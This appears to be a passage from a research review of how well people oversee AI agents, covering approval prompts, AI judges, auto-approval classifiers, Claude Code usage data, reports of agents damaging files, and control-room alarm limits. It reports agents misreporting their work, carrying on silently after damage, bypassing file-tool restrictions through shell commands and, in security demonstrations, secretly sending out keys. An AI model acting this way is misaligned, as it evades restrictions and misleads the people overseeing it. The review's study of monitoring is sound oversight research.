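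The reviewers first received an organised summary of the changed code, the requirements and what might be missing, but nobody had checked the summary's claims. The main comparison used 122 submissions, 90 of them defective. The smallest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected 70% of the defective submissions and 75% of the good ones, so it did no better than chance. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, rejected 69% of the defective submissions and 62% of the good ones.

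The reviewers then received the results of the software projects' official tests. Llama-3.1-8B now rejected 98% of the defective submissions and none of the good ones, while GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. The largest reviewer did slightly worse than the smallest, rejecting 90% of the defective submissions. Guo and colleagues conclude that a weak reviewer can be reliable if an independent check resolves the disputed question, a property they call "groundability".

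The official tests made the job very easy because the experiment used the same tests to define which submissions were correct. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound. New work seldom comes with such tests, so they also built a system that writes its own. It keeps a test only if the original code fails it, which suggests the test checks something the agent was supposed to add. If the automatic checks are inconclusive, the system sends the submission to Llama-3.1-8B.

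This more realistic system caught 76% of the defective submissions but also rejected 66% of the good ones. Its automatic checks settled only 36 of 121 submissions, and Llama-3.1-8B made 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. Failing a generated test was fairly good evidence of a defect, since 82% of the resulting rejections were correct. But only 30% of the submissions that the system accepted for passing a test were good, hardly more than the 26% of all submissions that were good.

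These reviewers were AI models, so the result may not apply to people. But it is consistent with Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, in which programmers checked an agent's code. Most of those who missed a fault had never run a test that could reveal it, and a tidier log would not have provided such a test.

### When an AI system judges first

Another way to help reviewers is to give them an AI system's opinion. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at a company that generates video advertisements from product pages. AI judges list possible defects, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. Human reviewers accept or reject each finding and add any defects the judges missed.

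Reviewers reported many more problems when they saw the AI findings. In 58% of scenes from the same 60 advertisements, a majority of the reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrong. Two reviewers who worked without the findings marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of those two had reviewed the advertisements with the findings two weeks earlier. That reviewer marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them.

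It is unclear how many of the extra marks were correct. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI judge's findings about products. On a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing its output, only 46% of the scenes it flagged were defective. The gap looks like automation bias, but the advertisements in the main study may simply have had more defects.

The figures for the separate set imply that the judge flagged about 26 of the 29 defective scenes and 30 of the 91 sound ones. In the main study it flagged 70% of scenes. If its error rates were the same in both, about 65% of the main study's scenes were defective and 83% of its flags were correct. In that case, the reviewers showed no sign of excessive trust by accepting 75% of its findings, and the unaided reviewers missed more than half of the defects. But if the judge raised false alarms more often in the main study, the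 reviewers accepted many of them. Only independent labels for the same advertisements could settle which explanation is right.

The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags from the AI judge that checked pronunciation. They also found many problems that the judges missed. Of the 88 reviews that reported a script problem, 60 would not have reported it if reviewers had skipped the question about the script whenever the AI judge found nothing wrong.

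AI findings also seemed to prevent fatigue in the one reviewer who worked both with and without them. Working alone, this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements but only 12% in the last 20, and the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With AI findings, the shares were 61% and 59%. However, a tired reviewer who accepts whatever the AI judge suggests would also produce a steady number of marks, so this doesn't show that the reviewer stayed attentive.

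The help did not save time either. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 without them, so a team using the findings could review about 29% fewer advertisements in the same hours.

Results were better in a trial where researchers knew the correct answers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases in which a creditor asks to win because the debtor has not responded. With an AI assistant that cited evidence from the case file, they made 62% fewer errors on the balance of the debt and 48% fewer on the debtor's address. They were also 24% to 34% faster on most requirements.

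That trial used court files, whereas an AI agent's work might mislead both the assistant and the reviewer. If the time saving carried over to AI agents' work, each person could review 32% to 52% more items. This would delay overload by 1 to 1.6 years under the growth formula from Naito's model, assuming load rises 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant.

An AI opinion may also make reviewers' judgements less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who rated a machine-learning paper from the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect, but the example shows why agreement among people who have seen the same AI verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

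Adding more AI critics may not restore that independence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of research papers. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer. The AI reviewers were still useful, as 82% of the points only they raised were correct. But a second AI reviewer would probably add fewer new points than a person would.

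### Choosing which cases a person sees

AI can also save reviewers' time by indicating which cases need them. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records. One audit asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. The proposed policy accepts answers above a chosen level of confidence and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

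reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%.

The difference arose because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet 5's confidence would be higher for the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance. Sonnet 5 could therefore send the clinician fewer correct answers for each mistake.

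Comparing systems at a single target can be misleading, though. Two other systems were equally accurate on their own, but one needed human review for 61.9% of cases and the other for 33.9%. The first had more informative confidence scores, but none of its usable cut-offs fell close to the target, so it had to send many more cases to reviewers than necessary.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without testing any clinicians, that 90% of the answers sent for review would end up correct. They calculated that GPT-5.4 would still meet the target if that rate fell to 80.5%, and Sonnet 5 if it fell to 67.7%. For comparison, people judged the web agent's answers correctly 73% of the time with its ordinary log. If clinicians also reached 73%, only Sonnet 5 would meet the target.

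Clinicians may well do better in their own field, but the cases they receive are the hardest ones for the AI. They also have to supply the right answer, not just recognise a wrong one. An organisation that wants to use such a policy therefore has to measure its reviewers on the cases the system sends them.

### Reasons before approval

To keep reviewers from approving out of habit, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the system would also ask them questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" These steps are meant to prevent reviewers from anchoring on the agent's answer, and they leave a record that others can examine later. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on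 AI, but do not measure how much time the extra steps would take.

By a rough calculation, asking reviewers to give a reason for every decision would probably take too much time. If writing one sentence takes 30 seconds, a decision on a plain prompt would take 46.3 seconds instead of 16.3, and the company with 1,000 actions an hour would need 12.9 reviewers instead of 4.5. If it couldn't hire more people, its reviewers could check only about a third as many actions. To stop as many harmful actions as before, they would have to raise their catch rate from 45% to 128%, which is impossible.

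Asking only about the riskiest 5% of actions takes much less time. It would add 25 minutes of work an hour, which is less than half of one reviewer's time. But the benefit then depends on whether the company can identify the riskiest actions in advance.

Recording a view beforehand also suits some kinds of review better than others. With an ordinary approval prompt, the reviewer is judging the agent's proposal, so they can't judge it before seeing it. With an AI judge, the reviewer can give a verdict on the action before seeing the AI's. Reviewing each video advertisement this way would probably take between 4.1 and 7 minutes, since the reviewer would review it unaided and then check the AI findings. The company would learn how often the findings changed reviewers' minds and, if it knew the correct answers, whether they changed them for the better.

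A written reason doesn't prove that anyone thought about the action. After 50 prompts, a reviewer might just type "looks fine" or copy the agent's explanation. The company would still need to plant faults to find out whether writing reasons made reviewers more careful.

### Judging the helper

AI help can reduce the number of items that people have to read, and the most optimistic claim is that it removes the human limit altogether. Suppose an AI checker flags 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's classifier did in its test on planted commands, and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. If 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, it flags about 22, of which 18 are harmful. At the ledger's pace, one person could review all the flagged actions in 12 minutes.

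However, the reviewer could easily make the result worse. Their job is to release the four harmless actions without releasing the 18 harmful ones. Someone who judged as well as people did with the ledger would release three of the harmless actions and four of the harmful ones. A warning from the checker would probably make the reviewer stricter, and it should, because more than four-fifths of the flagged actions are harmful. But a reviewer who always agreed with the checker would not change any of its decisions.

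The other two harmful actions are among the 978 that the checker passed. To find them, a person would have to read all 978, of which only 0.2% are harmful. That share is lower than the 1% at which people missed many more targets in visual search. Anthropic's testers also added little at this stage, catching six cases that the classifier missed, compared with the 937 it caught. AI help therefore raises capacity most where the helper is already reliable, and people still have the hard task of noticing when it has failed.

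How well people use AI help is still largely unknown. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open question whether people tend to rely on AI assistance too little or too much, given how accurate it is. The agenda also calls for ways to help human auditors stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine.

An experiment could test reviewers' reliance on an AI helper by planting errors in its advice as well as in the agent's work. The helper would flag some harmless actions as harmful and clear some harmful ones as safe. Researchers would measure how often reviewers overrule the false warnings and how often they stop the harmful actions that the helper cleared. Reviewers would also need to see cases where the helper is right, because otherwise someone who always did the opposite of what it advised would get a perfect score.

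## Records of how people supervise deployed agents

Companies whose customers use agents for real work have records of how people supervise agents when nobody has asked them to act as reviewers. These records cover far more people than experiments do, but the companies usually don't know whether a user caught a fault, as an experimenter who planted it would. Much of the published data comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code.

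### Approvals, refusals and switched-off prompts

Claude Code's 97% approval rate does not show on its own how well people review, because perfect reviewers could produce the same rate. The change over time is a little more informative. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in an earlier article. If the company counted both rates in the same way, refusals more than halved, from 7% of prompts to 3%. Reviewer fatigue could explain the drop, but so could an agent that proposes fewer bad commands.

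Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, a far higher rate than for individual commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be right, since a plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives before the user has turned to something else. But a plan also contains many decisions, and a user may reject it over just one. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%. People could therefore reject plans 13 times as often as commands without examining any step more closely. Many rejections may also reflect a preference for another approach rather than a concern about safety.

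The approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, and many users have arranged to see fewer. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer) without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, since an agent that may run any Python program can use one to delete a folder. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule left themselves little to review.

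These choices make the approval rate harder to interpret. People who approve everything at a glance have the most reason to switch the prompts off, which removes their sessions from the rate. Standing rules also remove many routine commands. The remaining prompts should therefore involve riskier commands and people who are more careful on average, yet those people still refuse only 3% of the commands.

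Switching prompts off also reduces coverage. Suppose people who see a prompt catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions and a quarter of sessions have no prompts, people would catch about 10% overall. Standing rules would lower that further.

Careless approvals can also weaken automatic review. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had allowed and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. In some cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier.

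Approval rates from before and after August 2026 will not be comparable, because Claude Code has a new default mode. In this mode, manual approval returns after a classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent can also ask for permission directly. Anthropic planned to make the same mode the default in most of its other Claude apps from late October. Users will see fewer requests in this mode, and a larger share of them will probably be risky, so a fall in the approval rate would not be evidence that people had become more careful.

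### Serious harm under manual and automatic approval

To find out which arrangement prevents more harm, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 represented damage such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

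Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison has the advantage of covering real work, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two arrangements were equally safe. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automatic. The system might flag automatic sessions more often because they run longer, or because an action the classifier blocked still looks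 suspicious in the log.

Automatic review was still optional, so users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic had warned that automatic review was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have used manual approval for the work where an agent could do the most damage.

Part of the gap in harm between manual and automatic sessions may also come from commands that nobody reviewed, rather than from bad decisions about the prompts people saw. In manual mode, a standing rule lets matching commands run without a prompt. Automatic mode sets the broadest rules aside, so the classifier checks the commands they would have allowed. Checking those commands would still be an advantage over manual approval as people use it, but it wouldn't show that the classifier judges better than an attentive person.

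The AI grader is another source of error, but its mistakes could produce a gap like this only if they were more common in manual sessions. If it wrongly found serious harm in 1% of harmless sessions of both kinds, the true rates would be about 5.4% and 1.4%, which are even further apart in relative terms. Mistakes could be more common in manual sessions because the grader had to judge what the user had asked for. Someone who knowingly approves a risky command has accepted it without requesting it, and the grader might count the result as unrequested harm.

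Anthropic could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning new users to one of the two modes, then counting serious harms per thousand sessions, including sessions that the safety system did not flag. People would also have to grade a sample to check the AI model's grades.

### Interruptions and initiative

Interrupting an agent mid-task takes more initiative than answering a prompt. The main field evidence on such interruptions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026.

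Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

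Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when that is necessary. On this view, experienced users supervise better because they save their attention for when it is needed.

The same numbers could come from people who have largely stopped reviewing. They might let the agent run while they do something else, and interrupt when they happen to look back or get tired of waiting. The reasons for interruptions give this view some support. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause:

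| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user already had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

None of these common reasons is specifically about preventing harm. Some of the corrections may have prevented it, and the remaining third of interruptions had less common causes. But most of the listed interruptions seem to be users directing the work in ordinary ways, which they can do without checking for dangerous actions.

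The rise from 5% to 9% may reflect longer turns rather than more frequent interruptions per minute. If users are equally likely to interrupt in any minute, longer turns contain more interruptions, and turns 1.8 times as long would account for the whole increase. Experienced users may well have longer turns, since they more often let the agent continue without approval and may give it harder tasks. A rate per hour of agent work would be more useful than a rate per turn.

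The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The figures on experience include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Reaching 750 sessions in that time took about five a day. People who like delegating work to agents may be more likely to use them this heavily, so the rise in automatic approval may partly reflect who kept using the product. Following the same people from their first session would show how much each one changed.

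Users also have less to correct when the agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could therefore mean that users are less vigilant or that the agent is causing fewer problems.

Telling selective supervision from neglect requires knowing which turns contained a harmful action. Suppose that 1% did. A selective supervisor might interrupt 80% of the harmful turns and 8.3% of the others, while someone who pays no attention to the agent's actions interrupts 9% of both. Both people interrupt about 9% of all turns, but the selective supervisor interrupts nearly nine times as many harmful ones. Independent graders could estimate these rates from a random sample of sessions. They would also have to check whether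 each interruption came early enough to prevent the harm, such as before the agent deleted a database.

A company could get stronger evidence by planting faults. It could display a harmless imitation of a dangerous action during a session and record whether the user interrupts before the action appears to finish. If experienced users supervise better, they should catch more of these planted faults than beginners watching the same kind of run.

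### When the agent asks for help

An agent can pause for clarification, so people don't always have to find problems themselves. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35% of pauses, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of pauses were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

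These questions can direct a user's attention to the right place only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. If it confidently misunderstands a task, it won't ask about the misunderstanding, and users who rely on its questions could answer them all correctly and still miss the most serious error.

Human involvement also seems to decline as tasks become more complex. Anthropic studied individual tool calls, which are actions such as running a program or sending an email, by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that people had some involvement in 87% of the calls for very simple tasks but in 67% of those for highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls, and researchers who checked its classifications by hand found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

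The same study classified only 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible. If a company's agents made 1,000 calls an hour, eight would be irreversible, and a person could review them in about five minutes at the 38.6 seconds each that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took with a full log. Reviewing only the irreversible calls would almost eliminate the capacity problem, but it depends on recognising them in advance, and an action that looks reversible may not be. Overwriting a file, for example, is reversible only if somebody has kept a copy.

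### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, covering 13 products from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm caused by the agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label them all, and then reviewed its work.

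Problems with human review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80 of these, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. Six involved both problems. Most of the 290 reports had more than one cause. The AI model contributed to 168, and the software that runs its commands contributed to 218.

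These counts can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how much damage went unreported. They also can't show that switching off prompts is especially dangerous, because users had done so in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts. That comparison is rough, since the reports also cover other products and many people may not have mentioned their settings.

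The reports are more useful for explaining how review fails. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command is a routine way to install software, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Even a rested, attentive expert who hadn't opened the file might approve it. In the 31 cases of this kind, people needed better evidence, because reading the same prompt more carefully would have helped little.

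A reviewer who refuses an agent's request may not prevent the harm. In 77 reports, agents could get around a restriction on their built-in file tools by using shell commands, for example to print the contents of a file they couldn't open with the usual tool. Manheim and Homewood's formula separates detection from remediation because a reviewer can recognise a dangerous action but block only one way of carrying it out.

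Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the reports that made the timing clear. The share for all damage is probably lower, since people can't report what they haven't noticed. The cases that users never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved an agent secretly sending out passwords or keys.

Even when people noticed the harm immediately, it was often too late to undo it fully. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. The agents rarely warned anyone. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account of its work. An agent's questions are therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does to important files.

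Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can then work without stopping, and the user reviews the actual changes at the end instead of guessing what each command will do. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents found and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes still awaited the user's decision, so the user would have to spot the damage. The system also has to ask permission before an agent reads sensitive files, because it can't undo a leak.

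### Supervision outside the approval prompt

Usage logs may miss some of the work people do to keep agents under control. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the results.

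This suggests that experienced users may still be supervising. A developer might restrict the agent to one folder, agree on a detailed plan and then let it run without approving each command. That session would appear in Anthropic's figures as fully automatic, perhaps with no interruptions, even though the developer had reduced the risk beforehand. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people do some of their supervision before the first command.

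However, developers also described shortcuts that could let faults through. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which would have missed every silent fault in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This is reasonable when mistakes are easy to fix, but the developer has to know in advance which mistakes those are.

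The interviews show what kinds of work supervision involves, but not how often developers do it or how many faults they catch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most were very experienced programmers. Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately chose heavy users, expecting other people to find supervision harder.

Heavy users of coding agents may also differ from companies that run agents in their products. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, who found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people. If an agent takes only a few steps before a person sees the result, proactive monitoring matters less than in a run of several hours.

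### Waiting agents and busy people

A company can get a fuller picture from its own staff, because it knows how they spend their time as well as what their agents do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) used such records in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck on what agents could produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in the Fortune article *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person.

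Waiting time shows that agents are usually ready to continue before people are ready to direct them, but people may not spend that time reviewing. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that the agents were waiting for new instructions, so many of the waits probably began after the agent had finished its task. Few were likely for permission to run a command, since Anthropic's staff use automatic review by default.

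The same 80% can also come from very different workdays. Suppose an agent works for one minute and then needs one minute of a person's attention. Someone who rotates through five such agents is busy all day, yet each agent works for one minute in every five and waits for the other four. Someone with a single agent who gives it a minute's attention and then spends three minutes on email keeps it waiting just as long, but has plenty of spare capacity.

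Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic's report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For supervision, less waiting could even be a bad sign, because the quickest way to keep an agent working is to accept its output without reading it.

The ratio of agent hours to human hours has a similar weakness. By August 2026, agents that employees used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to Diario TI, the calculation assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week, adds up the running time of all agents and their helper agents, and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. Ten helpers that each run for an hour under one employee therefore count as ten hours, whether they produce ten documents for that employee to check or one short answer.

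The amount of output is a more direct measure of review load. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything that their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four departments. Their coverage ratios depend on how many hours a week people can spend reading:

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Coverage ratio with 40 hours of reading a week | Coverage ratio with 10 hours |
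|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

An engineer would need more than two and a half weeks without sleep to read one week of output. In ten hours, they could read about 2% of it. Much of the rest may not need reading, because it includes intermediate steps and code that the engineer can test by running it. But if the engineer chose the 2% at random, even perfect judgement would catch only about 2% of the faults. How well the engineer or a filter selects what to read therefore matters far more than reading speed. The legal team can't test a contract for wrong clauses by running it, as an engineer can with code.

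Employees have responded by spending more of their sessions managing agents. This "meta-work" includes writing instructions, building monitoring tools, coordinating agents and checking their results. It rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, according to Diario TI, and Hochstein reports that it was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. The increase shows that supervision has become a larger part of the job, but the figures are shares of sessions, not working hours. They also combine checking with other management, so an employee could do more meta-work while reading less of what the agents produce.

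Deciding which agent to attend to also takes effort. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would if they were bleeding. Some employees have set up another agent to sort the requests. This saves time if the sorting agent can recognise emergencies, but an urgent request that it ranks too low may wait behind many trivial ones.

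Anthropic's staff aren't typical, because they build the agents and have adopted them unusually thoroughly. But a survey of 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia suggests that checking AI output takes considerable time elsewhere too. Christopher reports in *AI is cutting hours of office work* that these workers spent an average of more than six hours a week checking results, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. Glean, which sells AI tools for the workplace, sponsors the research institute behind the survey. The survey didn't test whether workers found the mistakes, but 41% said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked. Those workers would struggle to judge the work properly, however much time they had to check it.

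## How control rooms, vehicles and patent offices have measured the same limits

Other fields have depended on human supervisors for decades, and some have measured what those people can do. Process plants limit the alarms each operator receives, robotics researchers calculate how many robots one person can run, and car researchers measure how quickly drivers take over from automation. Patent offices have records of how examiners' decisions changed when they had less time for each one.

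Many of these numbers come from tasks where the right response is fairly clear once someone notices the problem. An AI agent's actions are more varied, the agent may explain them persuasively, and a reviewer can look at a harmful action without recognising that it is harmful.

### Alarm limits in process plants

In a refinery or chemical plant, a console operator runs one part of the process and responds to alarms, such as a warning that a tank is overfilling. Two documents set the usual limits on how many alarms that person should receive. EEMUA 191 is a guide that a British engineering users' association first published in 1999, and ISA 18.2 is an American standard with similar numbers. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, list EEMUA's categories, which leave some gaps:

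| Situation | Alarms per operator in ten minutes | EEMUA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Under 1 | Very likely acceptable |
| Normal running | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| Normal running | 5 to 10 | Likely too demanding |
| Normal running | Over 10 | Very likely unacceptable |
| Just after a major upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
| Just after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
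| Just after a major upset | Over 100 | Excessive, and operators will probably stop using the system |

An alarm flood starts when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. Under the ISA standard, a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in flood, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021).

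The limits for normal running and for upsets rest on different reasoning. In normal running, the Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. For upsets, researchers filmed operators in a realistic simulator and estimated that each alarm took an average of 49 seconds. Earlier work on mental workload suggested keeping people busy for at most 80% of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about a minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes. However, EEMUA had published the limit several years before this analysis, so the analysis supports a number that engineers had already chosen.

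Later experiments suggest that the limit was set cautiously. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Uhack (2010) had 39 people run a simulated pipeline and found that performance dropped severely between 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) tested 25 working operators for an hour at a time. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate of 15 alarms in ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds at the highest rate of 30, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*. A backlog formed at the highest rate, as expected from the coverage ratio, because handling 30 alarms one at a time at 26 seconds each takes 13 minutes.

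These operators had no other duties, and they kept up with urgent alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones, which made up 80% of the total. A person reviewing an AI agent's requests could do the same only if something had already sorted them correctly by risk.

At ten alarms in ten minutes, the professionals and the students from the first study performed about equally well, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. A test of AI agents' reviewers at a comfortable pace might therefore not show which reviewers can cope with a busy day.

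Plants often exceed the limits. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives averages of 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation, against EEMUA's recommended 144. Reising and Montgomery's data came from 37 consoles, mostly better-performing ones. Half had a monthly average below about 1.8 alarms in ten minutes, which EEMUA would call manageable. But 35 of the 37 had ten-minute periods with more than 30 alarms, and 24 had at least one period with more than 100. A company that reported only its average number of approval prompts per hour could hide similar peaks.

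The limit of ten alarms doesn't apply to approval prompts. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says every alarm should have a defined response. An approval prompt has none, because the reviewer must first work out whether anything is wrong. The prompt can also come with a fluent explanation of why the action is fine, which a pressure alarm doesn't.

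The method behind the limit is more useful than the limit itself. Reviewers who worked at the typical speed of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers and were busy 80% of the time could answer about 29 plain prompts in ten minutes, or 12 prompts that each came with a full log. Keeping to these rates gives reviewers time to answer, but doesn't ensure that they answer correctly.

A company could use the flood measure almost unchanged by counting the share of ten-minute periods in which requests exceed its chosen limit. It could also identify the few sources that produce most of its requests, as plants do with alarms. But fewer requests aren't always better. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues argue in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that attempts to reduce alarms have disappointed because they deprived operators of information. Routine requests may similarly help a developer follow what an agent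 is doing.

Safety engineers also estimate the operator's reliability. HSE's *Control systems* gives a typical assumption that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten, or at best one time in a hundred if the designers took exceptional care. That is a catch rate of 90% to 99%, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The engineers' figures are planning assumptions for people with a known response to a clear signal, so anyone who used them for approval prompts would probably greatly overestimate the protection.

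### How many robots one person can run

Robotics researchers start from how long a machine can work alone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as the time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots that one person can run, called fan-out, is

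fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot works alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, fan-out is 15/3, or 5. While one robot works alone, the person has just enough time to attend to the other four.

This assumes a perfect operator. As Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out, such a person answers every robot at once, is never idle while one needs help, and always attends to the right one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time that robots spend waiting:

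fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example also waits three minutes for attention, its fan-out falls from 5 to 3.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the person dealt with another drone, and 82 seconds while the person worked out what to do and sent instructions. Waits were longest, averaging 264 seconds, when a drone needed help and the person hadn't noticed. In the harder of two sessions, including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software people used. These figures are rough because only three people used each version of the software. Everyone supervised four drones, so the study didn't test the predicted limits directly.

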